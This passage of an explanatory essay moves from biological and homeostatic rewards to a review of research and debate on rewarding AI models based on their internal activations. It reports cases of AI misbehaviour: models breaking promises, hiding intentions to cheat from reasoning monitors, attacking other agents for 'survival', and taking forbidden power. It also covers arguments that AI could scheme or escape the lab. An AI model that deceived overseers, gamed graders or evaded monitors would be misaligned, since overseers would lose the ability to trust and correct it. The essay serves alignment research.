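Experiments with real animals also show that sensing matters. Keramati and Gutkin cite one in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water either to the mouth or directly to the stomach. Animals that received water in the mouth switched to the yellow key, but those that received the same amount in the stomach did not. In another experiment, rats received a signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, they learned to counteract the drop. When the signal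 came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. An outside supervisor can thus disturb an animal's internal state with a misleading signal about what is coming.

A reviewer for the journal eLife objected that people often do things that are bad for their bodies, such as overeating and taking drugs. The bonus for taste partly answers this objection, but Keramati and Gutkin added it to explain overeating, so its success there is weak evidence for the theory. They also acknowledge that the theory doesn't yet cover rewards with no known set point, such as those from novelty.

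### Innate circuits and caregivers

A young animal has two supervisors, its innate brain circuits and its caregiver, with very different access to it. The circuits monitor its body, produce hunger and pain, and send signals that drive learning. For example, the hunger hormone ghrelin excites dopamine neurons, while leptin and insulin, which signal stored fat and available carbohydrate, inhibit them. A caregiver can feed, comfort or scold the animal, but can't directly set how hungry it feels or how rewarding it finds comfort. Painkillers are a partial exception, because they let a caregiver change an internal sense. The caregiver also knows things that the innate circuits don't encode, for instance that a vaccination is worth the pain.

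An article in the magazine Asterisk describes Steven Byrnes's hypothesis about how the innate supervisor works. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and hippocampus, starts out knowing little and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by the genes and supplies the rewards and other training signals. It also has its own senses. For example, its superior colliculus can respond to faces and threats before the cortex has learned what a face is.

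The steering subsystem has no concept of a colleague, yet people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of one. Byrnes suggests that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions from activity in the learning subsystem. For example, a baby laughs when something seems slightly dangerous but is basically safe, such as tickling. As the child grows, a Thought Assessor could learn which jokes and awkward moments produce the same reaction. Innate circuits could then reward ideas and beliefs they did not evolve to recognize.

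The evidence supports the general picture better than the details. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if genes build a complicated steering subsystem there. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which may require many cell types anyway. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different parts of a learning centre. This supports the idea of many training signals, but not Thought Assessors in particular. The biology and the algorithms aren't fully worked out, even according to the Asterisk article, which is sympathetic to Byrnes. The steering subsystem also changes somewhat with experience, so the division between steering and learning isn't perfectly clean.

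In songbirds, a reward inside the brain can depend on something the bird learned from others. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises alone. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to the memorised song or further from it, so the older bird doesn't have to be there to correct the young one.

### Keeping a caregiver's rewards

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built artificial learners that do something similar. The learner moved around a 5 × 5 grid with three obstacles and a green square. A caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 for reaching the square, and each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. After the caregiver left at 6,000 episodes, an ordinary reinforcement learner quickly stopped going to the square, because walking there now brought only penalties.

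A second learner also trained an internal model to predict the caregiver's reward for each action in each state. After the caregiver left, this model supplied the missing rewards, and the learner kept reaching the square as often as a learner whose caregiver stayed.

Setting the learning rate to 0 would also have stopped the first learner from forgetting, but a learner frozen in this way can't improve. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner tested this by training learners on grids with one obstacle and then giving them grids with five. Those that kept learning from the internal model did significantly better than frozen ones, and did not differ significantly from learners that still received the caregiver's true rewards. The internal model may have worked better on the new grids than the policy because it only had to recognise a good outcome, while the policy had to find a route to it.

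The method also worked when the caregiver rewarded helping. In this version, a boulder blocked another agent's path to the square, and the learner earned a reward only when the other agent got there. With the internal model, the learner kept moving boulders after the caregiver left.

The method failed when the internal model had too little training. With a twelfth of the data, the learner earned more and more internal reward after the caregiver left but reached the square less often, because it had found loops that the model wrongly rated as good. The caregiver's true rewards can correct such a learner while the caregiver is present, but afterwards the learner has only the faulty model to guide it.

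The caregiver in these experiments had only external access, yet its rewards led the learner to develop an internal source of reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to training language models with a reward model based on human ratings, but developers usually keep that reward model outside the finished chatbot, where they can test and replace it. The experiments made internalisation easy. The learner always knew whether the caregiver was present, so it never mistook absence for disapproval, and the caregiver wanted only one simple thing.

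### Artificial agents with internal senses

The idea of building machines with needs goes back at least to the mid-twentieth century, when Ross Ashby defined survival as keeping certain "essential variables" within limits. *Life-inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* describes later robots with artificial hormones, including some that tolerated a larger energy deficit where energy was plentiful. In *[Social] Allostasis* (2025), hormone-like signals shift the set points of simulated animals that need food and company.

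Several groups have trained agents on homeostatic rewards. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared definitions of these rewards and found that rewarding the change in drive worked best (*Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*). Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) review extensions to camera images, continuous movement and real robots (*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*).

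Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether seeing another agent's need is enough to make an agent help. They gave one agent access to food and trapped its partner where there was none. An agent that could observe its partner's energy level, but whose own drive didn't depend on it, didn't learn to share. Agents did learn to share when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to their own. Those that could also observe the partner's energy level were better at feeding the partner when it needed food.

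In a further test, the agents had to infer the partner's energy from its outward expressions, which they learned to interpret by studying their own. The pair survived for about 350 steps when the agent could only observe, about 2,150 when the partner's drive counted toward the agent's motivation, and over 2,600 with both. The basic result follows largely from the set-up, since sharing could never help an agent that cared only about its own energy. But it shows that knowing about a need is separate from having a motive to meet it, and that a supervisor might have to supply both.

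*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) simulated an agent that had to find food and water but had only noisy readings of its needs. When each of its four body signals was correct 65 per cent of the time, the agent survived 19.9 per cent of trials. Another agent kept the same total accuracy but made the signal for its most urgent need 90 per cent accurate and the other three about 57 per cent. It survived 41.4 per cent of trials. An agent that instead improved the signal for its least urgent need did worse than the agent whose signals were equally accurate. So a supervisor could endanger such an agent without setting a false reading, by making the signal for an urgent need noisier.

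Much of the other work consists of proposals. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, distinguishes internal senses from ordinary telemetry, such as a temperature log that only an engineer reads. A signal counts as an internal sense only if it represents the system's condition relative to the limits within which it can function, influences what the system does, and helps keep it within those limits. One suggested design subtracts a penalty for poor internal condition from the task reward. Candia-Rivera hopes this would stop task success from making up for internal breakdown, but subtraction alone can't guarantee that, because a task reward of 10 still outweighs a penalty of 4.

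### Do language models have internal senses?

Researchers have given language models energy levels by writing them into the prompt. The agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) read their energy and remaining lifetime as text at every step. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure. These agents lose energy and die when it reaches zero. When the route crossed lethal poison, obedience fell from 100 to 33 per cent in three of the eight models, while three others always obeyed. All the percentages are multiples of a sixth, so there may have been only six trials per model.

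In another test, two agents were running out of energy with no food available. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the prompt described the situation as a game. This suggests that the model was responding to the story in the prompt, which was the only place the energy shortage existed.

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) gave agents something like emotions. The rules forbade the agents from taking power from a grid that supplied hospitals, but they were able to do it. A program raised an agent's "guilt" level when it took this power and its "satisfaction" level when it helped others. Once a level passed a threshold, the program described the feeling in the agent's prompt. This reduced violations by up to 54 per cent, but the sentence about guilt may have just reminded the model of the rule. In all three studies, a supervisor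 could change the "sense" by editing text, which requires only external access to the model.

*Agentic Control in Variational Language Models* (2026) describes an experimental model whose own internal uncertainty helps select its next action, while a regulator keeps its internal activity within a healthy range. The uncertainty signal comes from the network's computation rather than from text in the prompt. But the regulator works during training, and the uncertainty that guides the model afterwards doesn't measure anything the model needs to keep running.

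By Candia-Rivera's standard, ordinary chatbots don't have internal senses either. Claude occasionally detects an injected concept, which shows that a model can detect a change in its own activations. But that ability isn't known to keep anything within limits, and a chatbot has nothing like the dog's energy level, which falls until the dog eats.

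## Should rewards depend on what the target is thinking?

If rewards depend only on visible behaviour, a target can earn as much by lying undetected as by being honest. Rewards that also depend on the target's thoughts could distinguish the two, but they give the target a reason to have thoughts that only look good to the detector. In one experiment, rewards based on probes of a language model's activations reduced its false claims, and the probes kept working. However, the conditions were favourable, and penalising a model for its written reasoning has had worse results.

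### Punishing a lie and punishing a detected lie

Steven Byrnes calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on the target's visible actions and the state of the world. The score in an Atari game is a behaviourist reward. So is the number a reward model gives to a chatbot's answer, since the reward model receives only the text. A non-behaviourist reward depends on something inside the target. For example, some reinforcement learners get a curiosity reward for finding things they couldn't predict, so a learner that doesn't know a room yet gets more reward for exploring it than one that does. Byrnes thinks curiosity makes an AI harder to align, so he doesn't claim that internal rewards are safer in general.

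In 2025 Byrnes argued that behaviourist rewards will eventually produce AI that schemes, meaning that it acts cooperative while looking for chances to do serious harm undetected. A supervisor can punish only the lies it detects, so its penalties fit both "lying is bad" and "getting caught lying is bad", but only the second also fits the lack of a penalty when a lie succeeds.

Suppose the simulated dog has 100 chances to steal a sausage. A sausage is worth 4, the penalty for a detected theft is 10, and the supervisor is watching on 80 of the 100 occasions. A dog that always steals gets 400 − 800, or −400. One that never steals gets 0, and one that steals only when nobody is watching gets 80. Raising the penalty to 1,000 wouldn't affect this last dog, because its thefts are never detected.

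Many learners choose at random, with probabilities that training adjusts. Say a learner follows one strategy with probability p and another the rest of the time, and the strategies earn R₁ and R₂. A basic policy-gradient method, which makes rewarded choices more likely, then changes its preference for the first strategy in proportion to

p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂)

If the dog is equally likely to be a careful thief or an honest dog, this is 0.25 × 80, or 20, so training pushes it towards careful theft. If the supervisor always watched, both strategies would earn 0 and training wouldn't favour either, so even perfect supervision during training wouldn't remove a tendency to steal when unwatched. The agent that Cloud and colleagues trained with ordinary rewards behaved much like the careful thief, avoiding the ghost only where the supervisor could see it.

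Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses AI agents that earn reward for completing a task and lose some when a monitor detects a safety violation. The agent gains from a violation if the extra reward is larger than the expected penalty, which in the sausage example means whenever the chance of detection is below 40 per cent. Training then favours treating safety rules as obstacles rather than as information about what people want. Baum offers this as an explanation for the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack although it seemed to understand its safety instructions. Separate safety training may not help, because an agent that can recognise it can learn to follow the rules only during that training.

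Byrnes also expects an AI that has learned to like undetected rule-breaking to want to copy itself out of the lab, because the copy could help with almost any goal. If the AI wants to write a great scientific paper, for example, the copy could run extra experiments or hire ghostwriters. Byrnes admits that this argument isn't conclusive, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the strategy that would earn the most reward. This step is also weaker than the first part of the argument because the dog has earned rewards for stealing sausages, while an AI in training has probably never earned any for escaping and would have to work out for itself that escape is useful. Byrnes mainly has in mind future AI that learns and plans somewhat like a brain, but he thinks the argument also applies to language models if their abilities come to depend mostly on reinforcement learning.

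Byrnes recommends setting traps for the AI as a check, but he doubts that punishing it for falling into them would change what it wants. A prisoner caught escaping several times still wants to leave, and will leave if a riot empties the prison. The AI would likewise learn which opportunities are traps. Training could also produce "follow the rules unless nobody can tell", even though "follow the rules" is simpler. Game-playing programs already learn exceptions of this kind, such as that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue.

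### Objections to the argument

One critic objected that an overseer only has to be good enough that the target can't systematically exploit its mistakes. Suppose the dog can't tell which 20 of the 100 occasions are unwatched. Each theft then has an expected value of 4 − 0.8 × 10 = −4, so the dog does best by never stealing, even though the supervisor would miss one theft in five.

Byrnes replied that his claim is about what the AI would do if it were sure of getting away with it, and he takes no position on whether it ever will be sure. If a small child who loves climbing wants to go to space, it is easy to keep the child on the ground but hard to remove the desire. The critic's overseer could likewise control an AI's behavior without giving it good motives. That control would last only until the AI learned to tell when the overseer was likely to miss something.

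Rewards also cover a limited time. If an AI's rewards depend only on what it did in the past hour, a secret plan that succeeds next year earns nothing during training. A stricter version, called myopic optimization from non-myopic approval, trains the AI to seek immediate approval for each step from an overseer who considers the long-term consequences. Byrnes rejects this version mainly because he expects it to make the AI less capable. He also argues that an AI that can imagine the distant future can care about it, whatever the timing of its past rewards, and gives the example of his ten-year-old, who has a thirty-year career plan.

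Byrnes also worries that training meant to produce only short-term desires could accidentally produce long-term ones. The critic answered that this shows scheming might happen, not that such AI is doomed to scheme. Byrnes agreed and called the point secondary. The critic's objection seems to me too strong to ignore for today's systems, because their reward periods are fairly short, but developers have reasons to lengthen those periods as they give AI longer tasks.

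Another proposal is to make the overseer smarter as the target improves, for instance by giving it AI assistants. Byrnes concedes that this might stop a target from working its way up from small deceptions to large ones, but he objects that the assistants would still miss some things and might be scheming too. The critic replies that a human who isn't scheming could supervise the training of a slightly more capable assistant, and each trusted assistant could then help oversee the next. Byrnes accepts this as a valid reply to what he wrote, though he doubts the approach for other reasons.

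Seth Herd asked whether the argument also counts against non-behaviourist rewards, which depend on what the target is thinking. If imperfect monitoring of behaviour teaches a target to hide its behaviour, imperfect monitoring of thoughts should teach it to fake the internal signs of sincerity. Herd still expects these rewards to be an improvement. Byrnes partly agreed, and said the argument certainly applies to some of them, such as curiosity.

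### Do models side with their grader?

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to please it behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their grader. They used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

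The researchers made two copies of a snapshot and trained both on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing repeated steps in the programming language Python, and that OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

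grader gap = (rate of comprehensions if the grader rewards them) − (rate of comprehensions if the grader rewards loops)

If the rates are 70 and 30 per cent, the gap is 40 percentage points. A model that sides with the leadership would have a negative gap. Reading so much about comprehensions might make any model use them more, but this would affect both copies and largely cancel out. The researchers could have put the claims in a prompt instead, but a capable model might disbelieve them or treat them as a test.

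The gap grew between early and late snapshots, on average over 14 coding tests and three choices of style. It changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and a fictional EU law. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than to authority in general.

Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish its task without that tool.

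| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before it saw any documents, the late snapshot broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87 per cent condition. So believing that the grader rewards finishing the task barely changed its behaviour, while believing that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest. It might not stay honest if it stopped believing that anyone was grading it.

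To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please one known authority. Their summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that the largest gap on short Python tasks always favoured that authority. The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

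These results support the first part of Byrnes's argument, that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow the reward process at the expense of what its developers want. They don't show a model planning to escape, and the snapshots lacked the safety training that a released model gets. The effect also may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after its reinforcement learning, and didn't find it.

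Where the effect does occur, rewarding good behaviour may not remove it. A model that correctly predicts what its grader rewards gets the same reward as a model with the intended goal, so R₁ − R₂ is zero. Højmark and colleagues add that training against a particular misdeed may only teach such a model that this misdeed now lowers its reward. Detecting the tendency required training copies of the model, which outside testers with only a chat window can't do.

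Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

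Suppose a model trains for 10,000 episodes, split evenly across its environments. It can practise a habit that works in only one environment for 1,000 episodes if there are 10 environments, but for only 10 episodes if there are 1,000. It can practise working out what the grader rewards in all 10,000 episodes either way. Doing what the user intends is also a general strategy, so variety should favour that too, except where the grader rewards something else.

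*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate by the end. The boundary where it begins to dominate is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor offsets each tenfold drop in the starting probability. For real models this is a hypothesis, and the toy model can't show how common reward-seeking is in them before training.

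### Rewards from a probe

In February 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Features as Rewards*, a test of rewards that come from activations. The company used them to reduce hallucinations, or made-up facts, in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion weights. A stronger model with web search can check facts, but checking every training example this way is slow and expensive. A model's activations often contain signs that a claim is false even as the model makes it, and a probe can detect these signs with little compute.

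Gemma first wrote long factual answers. Gemini 2.5, using web search, then labelled the claims as true or false and judged attempts to fix the false ones. Goodfire trained several probes on these labels. One finds factual claims in an answer and another estimates whether each claim is false. When a claim looks false, Gemma writes several possible responses. It can correct the claim or retract it, which means admitting that the claim may be wrong. Two more probes score the corrections and the retractions, and these scores go into the reward:

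reward = probe score × legibility × relevance

The original Gemma scores whether the response is readable and on topic. Because the reward is a product of its terms, gibberish with a probe score of 0.9 and a legibility score of 0 gets a reward of 0. Goodfire trained the model for about 360 steps, and scoring each response this way cost about a ninetieth as much as scoring it with Gemini.

The headline result is a 58 per cent fall in hallucinations on 999 prompts that the company had kept out of training. The baseline is the original Gemma with no monitoring, and most of the fall depends on running the probes while the model answers:

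| Set-up | Fall in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Original model, with probes and corrections added to the answer as it writes | 31% |
| Trained model, with probes and corrections kept separate from the answer | 31% |
| Trained model, with probes and corrections added as it writes | 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim | 58% |

Adding a correction straight away helps because the model then doesn't build further claims on the mistake. With the same monitoring, the original model still produced 69 per cent of the original number of hallucinations, while the full system produced 42 per cent, or about 39 per cent fewer. So the training helped, but by much less than the headline figure.

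The model made about 63 factual claims per answer both before and after training, so it didn't achieve this by saying less. Its scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so any consistent mistakes could have affected both. Goodfire checked samples by hand to guard against this.

The reward probes identified successful corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original model's. The probes for false claims, which were not used in the reward, caught 56 per cent of the trained model's hallucinations.

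Goodfire considers this evidence that training on internal readings needn't ruin them. But during training the probes read a frozen copy of Gemma as it processed the new model's text, so the new model's own activations never affected its reward. By Byrnes's definition this is a behaviourist reward, because anyone with the frozen copy could calculate it from the text alone. The new model could have learned to write text that the probes misread, and it seems mostly not to have done so. But disguising its own activations wouldn't have raised its reward, so the experiment can't show whether a model would disguise them if that raised its reward.

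A reward based on internal readings can also fail when the target doesn't learn anything. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested a simulated robot controlled by a neural network called Octo-Base. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.) The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features that seemed related to success. They then generated several sequences of movements and had the robot carry out the one whose features scored highest.

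The scores rose well above those of randomly chosen sequences, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes. It also succeeded in one of four when the researchers chose sequences at random or used random features, and in all four when they left the network unchanged. Four episodes are too few to measure a success rate. Still, the robot had no chance to learn to make the features misleading, so that can't explain the result. The features may have accompanied success without causing it.

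### Training against the detector

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected to this kind of training in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." When training penalises a thought the detector recognises, the target can either stop having the thought or keep having it in a form the detector misses. Either way, the penalty disappears and the supervisor sees the same improvement in the detector's readings.

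In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training on such readings "the most forbidden technique". He argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model produced it or on what their tools show about that process. Developers use those tools to detect misbehavior, and training on the readings would make the tools unreliable where developers need them most.

OpenAI researchers tested a penalty of this kind on written reasoning in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). They penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but hid its intention. A supervisor that read only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. The researchers recommend against strong pressure on what models write in their reasoning.

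Written reasoning is easier to change than activations in one respect, because a model can omit a sentence and still do the computation it would have described. The result therefore doesn't prove that a penalty on activations would fail in the same way.

### Separating beliefs from desires

Byrnes accepts this objection for language models. But in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he argues that human brains use internal readings as rewards without immediately having the same problem. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away and out of sight. The belief exists only as activity in a learned model of the world, so the brain's reward system must somehow respond to that activity.

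He explains this with a simplified brain that stores beliefs and desires separately. Beliefs determine how strongly a plan activates each concept (b₁, b₂ and so on), and desires are weights d that score the plan, as in Herd's proposed critic:

V = d₁b₁ + d₂b₂ + …

Rewards change the weights d, while the beliefs that produce b change only when the brain's predictions turn out to be wrong.

Suppose the dog considers knocking over a vase. It expects the crash to be fun and its owner to be upset, so both concepts have strength 1. The weight on fun is 3 and the weight on an upset owner is 0, so the plan scores 3 and the dog knocks the vase over. A detector that reads "owner upset" then triggers a negative reward, which lowers the weight on an upset owner to −5. The plan now scores −2, so the dog leaves the next vase alone.

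The dog could also avoid the penalty by no longer recognising that its owner is upset. But in this design the reward can't directly teach it this, because the reward doesn't change its beliefs. If the dog did lose the concept, it would be surprised when its owner shouted, and learning from that surprise would help restore the concept. In a language model, however, the same training signal can change weights throughout the network, including those that produce the activations the detector reads.

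On 13 February 2026 Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the target can already think of two deceptive plans, one that sets off the detector and one that doesn't. The rewards won't create the undetected plan, but they will make it more common if the target happens to try it. In the policy-gradient formula above, a strategy's probability can grow from 0.001 but not from exactly zero. A plan that only partly avoids the detector might also earn a little more than an obvious one, and the target could then improve it step by step. Herd's objection therefore still has some force, because keeping beliefs separate protects them from direct pressure but doesn't stop the rewards from favouring plans the detector misses.

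Desires can also affect beliefs indirectly, by changing what someone pays attention to. A person who finds the news upsetting may stop reading it, and will then feel less compassion without becoming a less compassionate person. Byrnes says that this kind of reward isn't very robust even in humans. He recommends studying the approach because it isn't obviously doomed, but accepts that it may not work at all.

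Applying the idea to a language model would require separating its desires from its beliefs. One suggestion is to use gradient routing to confine the effect of such rewards to the weights that hold desires. Nobody knows whether current models have such weights, or whether engineers could create them without making the model less capable.

A reader of Byrnes's post suggested avoiding the problem by changing a model's instructions instead of its weights. An automated process rewrites the instructions to earn more reward. The supervisor reads them only when training ends, and can then edit them or start again. Because the supervisor's opinion of the instructions doesn't affect the rewards during training, nothing encourages the process to disguise what it has learned. This works only while the instructions stay in language people understand.

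### When might it be acceptable?

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that researchers should find out when training on internals works. All training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no basic reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for internals. Internal readings might also help with goals that are hard to define from outside, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reason and not because it knows someone is watching.

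"Training on internals" covers several methods, and Nanda expects their risks to differ:

| Method | What it does | Nanda's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score in the training objective | Tells each weight how to change the score | Gives the model strong signals about how to break the probe |
| Probe score in the reward | Tells the model only how well it scored | Seems less worrying, though the probe could still break |
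| Changing activations during training | Adds or removes a direction while the model learns | Promising for shaping what the model learns from its examples |
| Retraining the probe regularly | Updates the probe as the model changes | Works better, but could make the model hard for any probe to read |

Nanda expects that if the probe is frozen, a supervisor could probably train a new one afterwards. Others disagree about which method is safest. One commenter expected that putting a probe score in the reward would be worse than putting it in the training objective, because the model might learn to avoid many probes at once, not just the one in use. Nanda replied that only experiments can settle this. He also pointed out that an ordinary reward model is much like a probe on the last layer of a language model, and that developers have used reward models for years without obvious harm to interpretability.

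Nanda's critics mostly want to keep a detector that developers never use in training. If training on behaviour teaches a model to hide something, developers can still look at its written reasoning, and then at its activations. If they also train on the activations and the bad signs disappear, they may have no way left to tell whether the model improved or learned to hide. Nanda answers that interpretability includes more than one tool, so a model that one probe can no longer read might still be readable with another probe or an activation oracle.

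Early in 2026, he also doubted that internal readings were reliable enough to be worth protecting as a test. That argument is weaker now, because Anthropic's audits later that year used activation readings to find signs of concealment and test awareness that didn't appear in the models' text. Developers therefore have more to lose by making those readings unreliable.

The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. One critic expects AI companies to adopt any method that appears to stop cheating unless someone has already shown that it hides the cheating, and thinks a method should instead be shown not to hide cheating before companies adopt it. Nanda thinks other researchers could easily test whether a method hides cheating, and that companies won't soon take the trouble to add internal readings to their training systems. Another commenter, though, estimated that the engineering would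 take a few days at most.

The debate continued in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"* (March 2026), *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (April; CoT means "chain of thought", or written reasoning) and *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (July). One way to decide when such training is acceptable is to ask how easily the target could disguise the thought without harming its reasoning, and how much it would gain by continuing the behaviour. Nanda similarly argues that training tends to take the easiest route, so a detector doesn't have to be unbreakable if behaving well is easier than breaking it.

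Hallucinations suit internal rewards fairly well by this standard, because Gemma earned nothing for keeping a false claim and could earn a high reward by admitting doubt. Cheating on a task suits them much less, because a successful cheat earns reward unless the detector catches it. Internal rewards are therefore most likely to teach concealment of the behaviours supervisors most want to use them against, such as deception and cheating.
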